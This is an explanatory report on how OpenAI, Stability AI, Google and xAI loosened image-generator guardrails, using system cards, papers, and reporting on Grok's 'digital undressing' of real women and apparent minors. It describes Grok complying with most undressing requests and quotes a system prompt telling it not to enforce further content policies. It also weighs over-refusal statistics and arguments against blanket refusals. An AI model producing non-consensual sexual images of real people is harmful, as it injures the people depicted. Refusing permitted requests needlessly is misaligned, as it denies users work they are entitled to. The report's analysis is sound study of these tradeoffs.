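# Loosened Guardrails in AI Image Generators and Departures from Safety Teams

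## What is a guardrail on an image generator, and what counts as loosening it?

An AI image generator makes pictures from written descriptions or alters pictures that users upload. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, and Grok from Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) all offer one. A guardrail is any rule, training choice, filter or access limit by which a company tries to keep its image generator from producing certain content. A company loosens a guardrail when it makes a change that leads the tool to produce content it previously refused. If users find a way past a filter that the company hasn't changed, the guardrail has failed but has not been loosened.

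Guardrails on AI images became widely disputed at the turn of 2026. Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that users of Musk's social network X discovered in late December that they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and get back a version with the person in a bikini or less.

Much of that dispute concerned non-consensual intimate images (NCII), which are nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also counts threats to make or share such images as NCII. It avoids the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, including generated ones where the law treats them the same as real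 ones, and an AI-made intimate image of a real child is both NCII and CSAM.

### The points at which a company can stop a request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator to undress her. The company's first chance to prevent that picture is when it chooses the model's training images. It can remove sexual images from the training set, and removing fewer of them loosens the guardrail.

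In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how unsafe training images affect a model's output. They trained the same model repeatedly on image collections that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe pictures, which covered nine categories from nudity to weapons. Each model then produced 10,000 images, nine-tenths of them from prompts written to draw out unsafe content. The unsafe share of the output rose from 16.6% when the collection had no unsafe pictures to 20.6% when they made up 1.2% of it and 26.4% when they made up 9.6%. On harmless prompts every model stayed near 1%, so ordinary users would not notice the difference. The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a collection of one million and 20.6% in a collection of eight million.

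Even when the researchers removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was unsafe. They attribute this partly to the model's ability to combine innocent elements. The model was small and learned mostly from AI-generated pictures, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial product. The direction of the effect seems reliable, however, since a second training run reproduced the main rates to within 0.4 percentage points.

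Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that follows the main one and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company can use it to teach a model to refuse or to comply, but can also loosen the model's guardrails by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of real photographs, all of them safe, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 points.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before any user request. In a chatbot, the language model that talks to the user usually passes image requests to the image generator, and the system prompt can include an instruction to refuse sexual edits of real people. This layer is the easiest to loosen because someone can delete a sentence without retraining any model.

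The next guardrails check the request itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public account of the model's risks and safeguards published in September 2026, describes the company's checks. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy. A separate monitor, a model that OpenAI trained to reason about content policies, then examines the text and any uploaded picture. The request about the colleague should fail at one of these two steps. If it passes both, the same monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it. A company can loosen these checks by switching one off, removing a category from the list, or requiring stronger evidence before blocking a request or image.

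OpenAI tested the whole chain on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the main new model, 1.09% of them led to a forbidden image being shown, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI warns that the test set does not resemble ordinary traffic. The results by category are more informative than the total. For hate imagery, 87.7% of the prompts produced a harmless picture and the safeguards blocked 11.9%, but for sexual imagery only 10.4% produced a harmless picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on blocking, so a company that relaxed its blocks would expect to see the effect there first.

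CSAM has an additional check. Companies compare the hashes of uploaded images, which are short digital fingerprints of the files, with lists of known abuse material, such as those kept by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports. This finds only copies of known images, so it would miss a newly generated picture. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, NCMEC now also offers a list of AI-generated CSAM, which would help with pictures that someone has already reported.

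Detecting new material requires a classifier, a model that scores an image for a forbidden kind of content. Hive's *CSAM Detection* distinguishes the vendor's matching service, which covers only known CSAM, from its classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company runs both kinds of check with tools from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and applies the classifier to generated images as well as uploads. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests. A company that drops its vendor loosens this layer even if its written rules stay the same.

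Companies also limit who may use an image generator, by age, account, payment and country. OpenAI, for example, bars children under 13 and restricts some content for users it believes to be under 18. Opening a sexual-content setting to free accounts, or to a country where the company had switched it off, also counts as loosening. Limits may also differ between two ways of getting images from the same company. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the programming interface refused requests that ChatGPT accepted. This is one customer's account, and OpenAI has not confirmed it in that thread.

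### The threshold and what it costs

A classifier gives content a score, and the company decides how high a score must be to block it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that returns a score for each category and a yes-or-no flag. Raising the cut-off is the simplest form of loosening, and it both blocks less harmless content and lets more harmful content through.

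In a hypothetical example, a tool receives 1,000,000 requests, 10,000 of which break the rules. A strict threshold catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the permitted ones, while a looser threshold catches 80% and wrongly blocks 1%.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests that slip through | 500 | 2,000 |
| Permitted requests refused | 49,500 | 9,900 |
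| Share of all refusals that are mistaken | 84% | 55% |

Refusing a request that breaks no rule is called over-refusal. It accounts for most refusals under the strict threshold because permitted requests are so much more common than forbidden ones. Judged only by user complaints, the strict filter looks much too strict. Loosening it spares 39,600 users a mistaken refusal and lets through 1,500 more forbidden images, or about 26 users spared for each extra image. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the images show. A cartoon with too much blood and a sexual picture of a real child should not be held to the same threshold.

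The tradeoff also depends on how people behave. If forbidden requests rise from 1% to 5% of the total, as might happen when a misuse becomes popular, the looser threshold lets through 10,000 forbidden images and the strict one 2,500. The looser threshold still spares about the same number of innocent users from refusal, which is now only about five for each extra forbidden image. A threshold that was sensible when misuse was rare can therefore be badly wrong a month later.

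Real filters face the same trade-off between missing forbidden images and blocking permitted ones. OpenAI tuned the classifier that looks for children in uploaded photographs to call doubtful cases "child". In its test the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children did not show one, and it recognised only 78% of the photorealistic adults as adults. OpenAI also tested letting the chat model refuse requests on top of its other filters. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the safeguards, the score for avoiding forbidden output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, and the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the score for not refusing permitted requests fell only from 0.996 to 0.993. Testing a guardrail only on borderline requests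 can therefore exaggerate how often it wrongly refuses requests in ordinary use.

Asked whether xAI could have prevented the Grok images, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that guardrails able to detect a child in a picture certainly exist. He listed three drawbacks: wrong refusals, slower responses and more computation. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). To save time, OpenAI first runs content through small, fast classifiers and uses the slower safety reasoning only on what they flag.

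### Rules, enforcement and new features

An acceptable use policy is a company's published statement of what users may make. It is separate from the product's filters, so a company can change either without changing the other. In early January 2026, Gold noted, xAI's policy prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children, while Grok was sexualising photographs of real women and, in some cases, of people who appeared to be minors. A company may also announce a softer rule openly, as when OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a shift away from blanket refusals in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

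How closely enforcement follows the written rule depends partly on the kind of filter. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of human-labelled examples rather than from the policy itself, so a new policy requires new training. OpenAI's newer filters take the policy as text along with the content they judge, so staff can change enforcement by rewriting the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these newer filters. It also says that it often launches a model with stricter policies and then adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

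In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters follow a policy when its text changes. They start from the premise that no image is acceptable or unacceptable in itself, and they wrote seven policies on nudity, each for a different kind of site. A classical painting of a nude passes under the policies for a general social network, a museum archive and a creative community, but is blocked under those for a family site and a lingerie shop, whose policy has no exception for art. A photograph of someone in a swimsuit passes on the social network but fails at the museum. The policies differ little on sexualised images of minors. Six of the seven block them without exception, and the one for medical reference exempts only medical or educational material.

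They used 28 policies of this kind, covering seven types of risk, to build a test of 2,000 cases on 265 images. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "allow" under some policies and "block" under others. Their Policy Shift Score pairs cases that have the same image but opposite right answers, and gives credit only if the filter gets both right, so a filter that blocks whatever looks risky scores zero.

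Most filters did badly. Llama Guard 4, Meta's specialised safety model, scored 1.6 out of 100, and the best commercial general-purpose model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 50.6. The researchers' own larger model, which they trained on pairs of policies that disagree about the same image, scored 72.1. It also scored 76.9 on F1, which combines the share of forbidden images a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. It took about 0.16 seconds per decision, compared with about six for Gemini.

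The model was right 86.3% of the time on types of policy included in its training, but only 69.9% of the time on new types, well below Gemini's 78.3% and the 90% that people achieved. Song and colleagues designed both the test and the winning model, and they used only still images and mostly English policies, so the ranking deserves some caution. The gap on new policies still matters for loosening, because a company that rewrites its rules cannot assume that its filter now enforces them. The filter may permit more or less than the new rules allow.

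A new feature can lead an image generator to produce more harmful images even if its rules and filters stay the same. For example, a generator that could only invent faces might gain the ability to edit uploaded photographs, which lets users alter a colleague's face. This is not loosening, because the existing guardrails are unchanged, though it may do more damage than a lower filter threshold would. Companies can add a guardrail together with the feature. When OpenAI brought photograph editing to GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not allow edits of photorealistic children at launch.

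### Three kinds of safety work

Safety work on image generators is divided among jobs with similar names. AI safety, in the narrow sense, means preventing severe misuse of a model. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI had the image model write answers inside pictures to test whether it could give dangerous help with biology or hacking. OpenAI found that the model was below its threshold for high risk but applied the biological safeguards anyway. Product safety means setting a product's safeguards, including most of the filters and thresholds described above. Trust and safety means moderating what users post on a platform by taking down images, suspending accounts and answering reports.

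The difference mattered in practice at xAI, which had a head of product safety and a separate leader for safety in the later stages of model training, while X had its own safety staff. Grok published its pictures as posts on X, but people who worked at the two companies told Gold that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted.

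## Why have OpenAI, Stability AI and Google changed their image rules?

OpenAI loosened several image rules on 25 March 2025, when it added GPT-4o's built-in image generator to ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom". The company published the new rules and its test results, and an employee argued for the change on her own blog, so outsiders can compare the stated reasons with what OpenAI did.

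### What ChatGPT began to allow

OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E, its earlier series of image generators, from depicting any public figure. The new tool could draw adult public figures from a written description, although OpenAI still aimed to block images of them that broke its policies, such as those on violence, hate and erotic content. Public figures could opt out of having ChatGPT depict them.

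ChatGPT could now also draw hateful symbols, such as swastikas, in critical, educational or neutral contexts, as long as the image did not clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. It could change people's physical or racial features on request. The earlier model had refused to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes "look more Asian", but the new one carried out such requests in tests for TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation*. OpenAI generally permitted violence in artistic or fictional settings. It also let users imitate a studio's style, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli spread across social media that week.

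OpenAI tightened other rules at the same launch. It added a refusal for images in the style of a living artist, tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, and reinforced its protections against CSAM. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI also promised "particularly robust safeguards around nudity and graphic violence" when a user supplied a picture of a real person.

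ChatGPT's refusals did not always match the new rules. An Axios reporter asked it for a mock magazine cover naming her mother-in-law as the oldest woman to win the Indy 500 (*ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines*, 2025). ChatGPT refused because the cover would put a real person in a fictional context. It turned people into characters from *The Simpsons* many times, then once refused on copyright grounds. Most of these refusals came when the image was nearly complete, so the reporter concluded that many of the checks ran at the end.

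The test results also show that OpenAI had loosened its rules on the kind of content where its safeguards were least accurate. On prompts from outside testers trying to break the safeguards, the score for avoiding forbidden output was 0.979 for erotic content and 0.952 for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. The scores for not refusing permitted requests were 0.884 and 0.795, respectively. If these scores are simple shares, about one in 20 prompts on violence, abuse or hate led to a forbidden image, and ChatGPT refused about one in five permitted requests in that category. On prompts meant to resemble real use, which covered all categories, ChatGPT refused almost no permitted requests, but about 7% of prompts still led to forbidden output.

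### Jang's argument against blanket refusals

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change two days after the launch in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that a company's employees cannot foresee what people will make, since every launch had revealed uses they had not imagined. She said employees also tend to weigh small pleasures, such as a better meme, against the worst case they can picture. They overlook what is lost when a model refuses, because nobody sees the images that were never made. Jang wanted OpenAI to ask whether an image could cause real-world harm or merely made its staff uncomfortable. She added that more precise technical controls had made the permissive policies possible.

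She is right that refusals do hidden harm, because even a fairly accurate filter refuses many innocent people when forbidden requests are rare. Her argument is weaker on who is harmed by a mistake. The user benefits from getting the picture, but the harm usually falls on someone else, such as the person in the picture or the group that it mocks. Altman's standard has the same gap. In the launch post that BGR quoted at length, he wrote that the tool should not create offensive material "unless you want it to, in which case within reason it does", where "you" means the user.

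Jang did not define real-world harm, but OpenAI's rules give a rough idea of what it covered. The company continued to block sexual deepfakes, sexual images of children, instructions for weapons and crimes, extremist propaganda, and the promotion of self-harm. A filter can often recognise these in the request or the picture itself. Other harms depend on what the user does with the image. The same picture of a student made to look heavier could be the student's own joke or a classmate's way of tormenting them. OpenAI acknowledged that users could bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. It let people report abuse through its help centre, which helps only after the image exists.

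Offensive images of historical events are another hard case. Perrigo reports in *How Those Studio Ghibli Memes Are a Sign of OpenAI’s Trump-Era Shift* that users quickly made Ghibli-style pictures of the 11 September attacks, Adolf Hitler and the murder of George Floyd. People would disagree about whether a cartoon of Floyd's death is merely offensive or harms his family, and Jang's distinction does not settle that dispute.

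Jang also argued that OpenAI could correct its policies as it learned from real use. This supports experimenting with rules when their failures would be mild and easy to notice. It is less persuasive for images of real people, because restoring a rule does not remove the pictures that users have already saved and shared.

### Who has to object

Jang explained the opt-out as a matter of fairness. OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let people decide for themselves. But a politician who wants to opt out has to learn that ChatGPT can draw her, find OpenAI's form and submit it, then repeat the process with any other company that offers one. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. Two weeks later, a commentary published by the Australian university UTS (2025) described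 a flood of images of public figures and suggested that politicians had either decided against opting out or did not know that they could.

The opt-out is also in tension with OpenAI's defence of free expression. The company said that allowing images of public figures would help satire and political speech, but any politician who dislikes being satirised can apparently fill in a form to stop ChatGPT from depicting them.

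OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, set a different rule for editing photographs, prohibiting users from editing images of a real person without that person's explicit consent. The same page offered the opt-out form to public figures whom the tool could draw from text alone. The written rules therefore protected private people better than celebrities, but the consent rule relied heavily on users' honesty because the person in an uploaded photograph is not present to confirm consent.

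OpenAI launched an app for Sora, its video generator, on 30 September 2025. The new model could use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. eWeek noted that owners could lose control of their work and the chance to negotiate payment before anyone used it. OpenAI had objected to proposals that would let owners opt out of AI training, citing "significant implementation challenges". It was therefore asking film studios to accept an arrangement it had called impractical for itself, though blocking a named character is probably easier than removing every picture of it from a training set.

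Within three weeks, Sora users had made what OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. called "disrespectful depictions" of him, and the company promised stronger guardrails for historical figures. In a joint statement reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI and the estate said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Estates could ask OpenAI to keep a person out of "cameos", Sora's feature for inserting someone's likeness into a video. Fortune found it unclear who would count as a historical figure and whether each family would have to apply separately. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported further tightening a few days later.

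By March 2026 OpenAI required public figures' consent before they could appear in Sora videos. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes measures to block them unless they had created a "character", the new name for a cameo. The owner of a character chose who could use it, and could withdraw permission or delete videos that included it, even other users' drafts. People who uploaded photographs of friends or family had to declare that they had those people's consent. OpenAI also said it honoured takedown requests from creators and blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works.

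OpenAI's 2025 guidance for still images let users depict a public figure until that person objected, while Sora blocked the depiction until the person agreed. The company justified the stricter rules for video by its realism, motion and sound. The argument about realism increasingly applies to still images too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) warned that, without safeguards, the model could produce more convincing deepfakes than its predecessors.

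### Stable Diffusion and Gemini

Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run. Users can remove any filter that checks requests or finished pictures, so the choice of training images matters more than it does for ChatGPT. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*, the company discarded any picture that a classifier gave more than a 0.1 probability of being explicit. Such a low cut-off probably removes many harmless pictures along with the pornography, such as photographs of swimmers.

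Users objected, and Stability AI released version 2.1, which VIPS's guide to the model dates to December. The company continued training the existing model instead of starting again. Stability AI's model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, lists 55,000 further steps at the old cut-off of 0.1, then 155,000 at 0.98. A step is one small adjustment of the model after it has processed a batch of images.

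The new setting excluded only images that the classifier was almost certain were unsafe. An image it rated 90% likely to be unsafe would have failed the old test but passed the new one. The training stage with the looser filter was short compared with the 2.0 base model's 1.4 million steps, but a short stage can have a large effect. Friedrich and colleagues found that even a small round of fine-tuning on safe photographs increased unsafe output, although they used a different model.

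Google came under pressure to change how its Gemini chatbot depicted people because of inaccurate images, and excessive refusals had little to do with it. When users asked for pictures of "U.S. founding fathers" or "German soldiers in WWII", Gemini showed multiracial groups, and TechCrunch describes the backlash that followed. An ordinary content filter would not have caught this, because a picture of a Black man in an eighteenth-century coat breaks no rule. The fault lay in what the tool added to requests that had a historically definite answer.

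The episode seems to have influenced OpenAI, too. Before launching its new image generator in March 2025, OpenAI tested whether it gave people historically wrong attributes that users had not requested. Willison thought that Gemini's early mistakes had inspired the test. The new generator matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. If a user did ask for inaccurate attributes, OpenAI expected the generator to comply.

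### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The 2026 text of OpenAI's general rules, *Usage Policies*, still prohibits harassment, defamation and intimate images made without consent. The October 2025 version also prohibited certain uses of a person's photorealistic likeness without consent. In a September 2026 system card, OpenAI stated that convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones, violate its policies. Neither that system card nor the one for ChatGPT Images 2.0 mentions the opt-out for public figures, so it is unclear whether the opt-out form still operates as it did in 2025.

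Some users still find the limits on public figures too strict. In *Feature Request*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked for an exception for traditional fine art, and a respondent passed the idea to the company. This single request does not show how often ChatGPT refuses such images.

The September 2026 test results suggest that images aimed at particular people remain difficult to police. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed a forbidden image 0.52% of the time for sexual content and 0.35% for political content, compared with 1.69% for abuse and 1.64% for a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. The abuse figure may rest on only one or two images, and OpenAI cautions that sample sizes vary, so the gap may be partly chance. Still, one would expect such a gap if harm depends on context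 that the filter cannot see.

In its "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 often responded to harmful requests with safe pictures instead of refusing. In OpenAI's tests, 6.7% of the images made in this mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. However, the filters caught a smaller share of the rule-breaking images in thinking mode (87.5%, compared with 96.1%), so the share of all images that broke the rules and went undetected was almost the same, at about 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode.

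These results support Jang's claim that precise controls can replace some blanket refusals, but they do not show whether ChatGPT now refuses fewer harmless requests. In March 2025 OpenAI published scores for both forbidden images and mistaken refusals. Its two 2026 system cards contain no overall score for mistaken refusals, so the public now has less evidence about the problem OpenAI gave as a main reason for loosening its rules.

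OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, so Sora's rules on likeness and copyright no longer apply to a product. Microsoft still lists Stable Diffusion 2.1 in its model catalogue, for research purposes only, and according to VIPS, community services still run it. Stability AI cannot tighten the filter on copies that people have already downloaded.

### Stated and inferred motives

The companies and their critics explain these changes differently. The table separates what the companies have said from what others have concluded or what the order of events suggests.

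| Motive | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Too many mistaken refusals | ChatGPT, 2025 | Jang's statement |
| Free expression | ChatGPT, 2025 | Statements by Altman and Jang |
| Better filters | ChatGPT, 2025 | Statements by Jang and OpenAI |
| Competition | ChatGPT, 2025 | Inference by The Decoder |
| Political pressure | ChatGPT, 2025 | Inference by Perrigo; OpenAI denies it |
| Business growth | ChatGPT, 2025 | Inference by Perrigo |
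| Avoiding lawsuits | Sora's copyright opt-out | Inference by eWeek |
| Complaints from the King estate | Sora's likeness rules | Joint statement with OpenAI |
| User complaints | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Order of events |

The argument that competition drove the changes rests mainly on timing. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images when OpenAI changed its policy. Willison, commenting on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, welcomed the change and noted that many organisations around the world could now produce good models. A company has less reason to refuse a borderline request when users can get the picture elsewhere, because refusing prevents less harm. But neither source offers evidence that OpenAI reasoned this way. Competition might explain why OpenAI loosened its rules,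 but it does not explain why they remained much stricter than Grok's. Adobe competed by taking the opposite approach, promoting its Firefly generator as safe for business because it trained only on licensed material.

Perrigo makes a more detailed case that politics influenced the change. Donald Trump and his allies had accused technology companies of censorship, and Elon Musk, then Trump's adviser and already a rival of OpenAI, had attacked ChatGPT as "woke". The month of the image launch, OpenAI asked the administration to exempt AI companies from 781 proposed state laws. Perrigo argues that good relations with the White House were vital to OpenAI's business prospects. TechCrunch adds that a Republican congressman had just sent OpenAI questions about censorship.

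OpenAI told TechCrunch that its moderation changes were not politically motivated and reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control. The company said this before the image launch, about a wider effort, announced in February 2025, to make ChatGPT refuse fewer requests. Perrigo himself notes that OpenAI had been widening access to its tools for years. The political climate could have affected the timing of a change the company already favoured, but its influence cannot be separated from that existing preference using the public statements alone.

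There is even less evidence about revenue. UTS cited a claim that ChatGPT gained one million users in an hour, and Axios reported that demand forced OpenAI to limit use even by paying customers. The looser rules on studio styles probably contributed, since Ghibli pictures drove much of the excitement. But the new generator was also far better at following instructions and writing legible text, so it is unclear how much of the demand came from the rules. A commercial benefit after the launch also would not establish that OpenAI changed its policy for that reason.

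## How were the limits on Grok's image tools relaxed?

xAI loosened Grok's limits during 2025 without publishing an explanation comparable to OpenAI's. Most of what outsiders know about its decisions comes from former employees who spoke to reporters. The fullest account is a Washington Post investigation of February 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI did not respond to their request for comment.

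The most direct accusations about motive come from lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. No court has yet tested these claims. Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026) that both complaints draw heavily on news investigations. A complaint that repeats an anonymous source's claim therefore does not confirm it.

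The table lists the main steps, the layer of control that each one affected, and the best evidence for it.

| Date | Step | Layer | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok gains a permissive image tool | Model and filters | A named reporter's tests |
| Spring 2025 | xAI asks staff to accept work with sexual material | None directly | Company document |
| Spring 2025 onwards | Musk promotes "user active seconds" | None directly | Two anonymous sources |
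| By summer 2025 | Staff may label sexual material that they used to skip | Training | Two anonymous sources |
| August 2025 | Grok Imagine launches with spicy mode | Product setting | Public launch |
| By late 2025 | Grok's system prompt includes "assume good intent" | System prompt | Company document |
| Late 2025 | Musk objects to limits on Imagine | Unknown | One anonymous source |
| December 2025 | Image editing opens to every X account | Access | Public launch |

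### From the first image tool to the labelling change

Grok began offering image generation to X's premium subscribers in August 2024, using Flux, a model made by Black Forest Labs. *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot* (Goldman, 2024) reports that users quickly made images of Kamala Harris as a dominatrix standing over Joe Biden. Grok also gave Goldman a picture of Barack Obama in a coffin. But when Goldman asked several times for a nude image of Taylor Swift, Grok always returned a clothed one, and it refused to show Harris in handcuffs.

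One reporter's handful of attempts is too few to establish how the tool usually behaved, but the results suggest that in 2024 Grok had loose limits on political and violent images and stricter ones on sexual images of a real person. The undressing of women in 2025 therefore looks like a change in the product, although it could have resulted from replacing Flux with a model that had weaker safeguards, without anyone deciding to permit such images.

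In spring 2025, xAI gave its human data team a waiver warning that their work would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The team oversees the hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs to improve them. Two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver, and the Post obtained a copy. Some staff took it as a sign that xAI would now produce whatever attracted users. The waiver alone does not prove that, because people who teach a filter to recognise pornography also have to look at it.

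The waiver came a few weeks before Musk formally left his government role in May. Siddiqui and colleagues describe him as a visible presence at xAI from early spring and a constant one after May, when he sometimes slept at the office. Soon after his return, human resources sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Two anonymous sources said he repeatedly used meetings to promote a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent conversing with Grok.

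A refusal tends to end a conversation, so a team judged on conversation time has a reason to reduce refusals. xAI's companion characters provide firmer evidence that the company used sexual content to hold attention. The Post verified source code from Grok's website that instructed Ani, an anime-style companion, to be jealous, show sexual interest and demand the user's complete devotion. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* also reported that the site had exposed Ani's prompt. These instructions governed conversation, not pictures, and no comparable company document about the image tools has become public.

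According to three anonymous sources, xAI originally advised several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two said the practice had changed by summer 2025, and a person who worked on the image generator said staff had permission to label AI-generated nudes. If these accounts are right, xAI loosened a limit on Grok's training, because developers use labels to teach a model which outputs they consider good, and labelling sexual images can make it better at producing them.

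However, a company also needs labelled nudes to train a classifier that blocks nudity, and the sources do not say how xAI used the image labels. The evidence is clearer for sound, where an employee who worked on Grok's audio recognition said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations, some of which depicted sexual violence.

The person who worked on the image generator also said that requests to "undress" someone were frequent from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the requests that reached a labeller may not have been typical. If it is even roughly right, Grok's protection of real people was already weak before spicy mode existed. X users had noticed the problem too, and a June 2025 post about it drew more than 27 million views.

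### Spicy mode

An xAI employee announced the "spicy" setting at the end of July 2025, and reporters were trying Grok Imagine by 4 August, according to press reports collected by the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an American advocacy group. The campaign group SVPA (2025) described four options in Imagine, one of them titled "Spicy". Users could now select a sexual setting instead of wording a request and seeing whether Grok accepted it. In one of the collected reports, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge contrasted the feature with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, which had safeguards.

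In August, Musk posted that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, Gold reported. This is the strongest evidence of a business motive because it is a public statement by the owner rather than a former employee's recollection.

xAI openly permitted sexual images of invented adults, which raise different issues from sexual images of real people. Musk later said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film, for American users who had turned on the adult setting. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, xAI's terms of service also warned that the system might generate "sexual situations".

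xAI announced no such permission for real people, but outsiders soon found that the feature affected them. In mid-August 2025, the federation led a coalition of fifteen groups that asked state and federal regulators to investigate. Its press release, *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* (2025), described nude videos made from Grok's images of celebrities and ordinary people. xAI thus had a detailed public warning less than two weeks after launch, and about four months before it brought the editing tools to everyone on X.

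### The written rules and the system prompt

Grok's system prompt suggests that xAI had loosened its rules on real people, although the company's *Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 2 January 2025, banned pornographic likenesses.

xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A user of the site also posted a copy of the prompt for the Grok 4 model (pre63, in *Safety Instructions*). It contained a ban on helping anyone create CSAM, including fictional depictions. It also contained the sentence "There are no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes", and an instruction not to enforce additional content policies.

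The list of prohibited activities in that copy covered hacking, phishing, weapons, drugs, attacks on infrastructure and sexual offences against children, but not sexual images of real adults made without their consent. The system prompt therefore left out the acceptable use policy's ban on pornographic likenesses. A model that followed the instruction literally might even treat that ban as an additional policy that it should not enforce.

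The prompt's wording about children was also permissive in places. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported in January 2026 that xAI's public guidelines told Grok to "assume good intent", to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence, and to remember that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily imply underage. The ban on CSAM applied to requests that showed clear intent. In effect, xAI required strong evidence of bad intent before Grok refused.

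There is a reasonable case for such wording in a text chatbot. Many people call adult women girls, and some teenagers are 18 or 19, so a model that refused whenever these words appeared would turn away many innocent users. The wording is much riskier when the model can make or edit pictures, because the legality of a sexual picture of a "girl" can depend entirely on her age, and a wrong guess may produce an abusive image of a child.

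Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, suggests that the sentence may also have backfired by drawing the model's attention to the link between these words and being underage. This is plausible, but he does not test it. His point about output checks is stronger. Grok already marked some images as unsuitable for work and hid them until users clicked, so it could have blocked them instead. Salvaggio acknowledges that this detection was often poor, so blocking would have missed some images and stopped some harmless ones.

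The published prompt is useful evidence, but it does not show when any loosening happened. Ars Technica found that xAI had last updated the guidelines about two months earlier, but not whether the previous version was stricter. The prompt also applied to the language model, and the image generator may have had separate instructions and filters. Nor did xAI always run the prompts it published. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, Willison noticed that the prompt text xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts.

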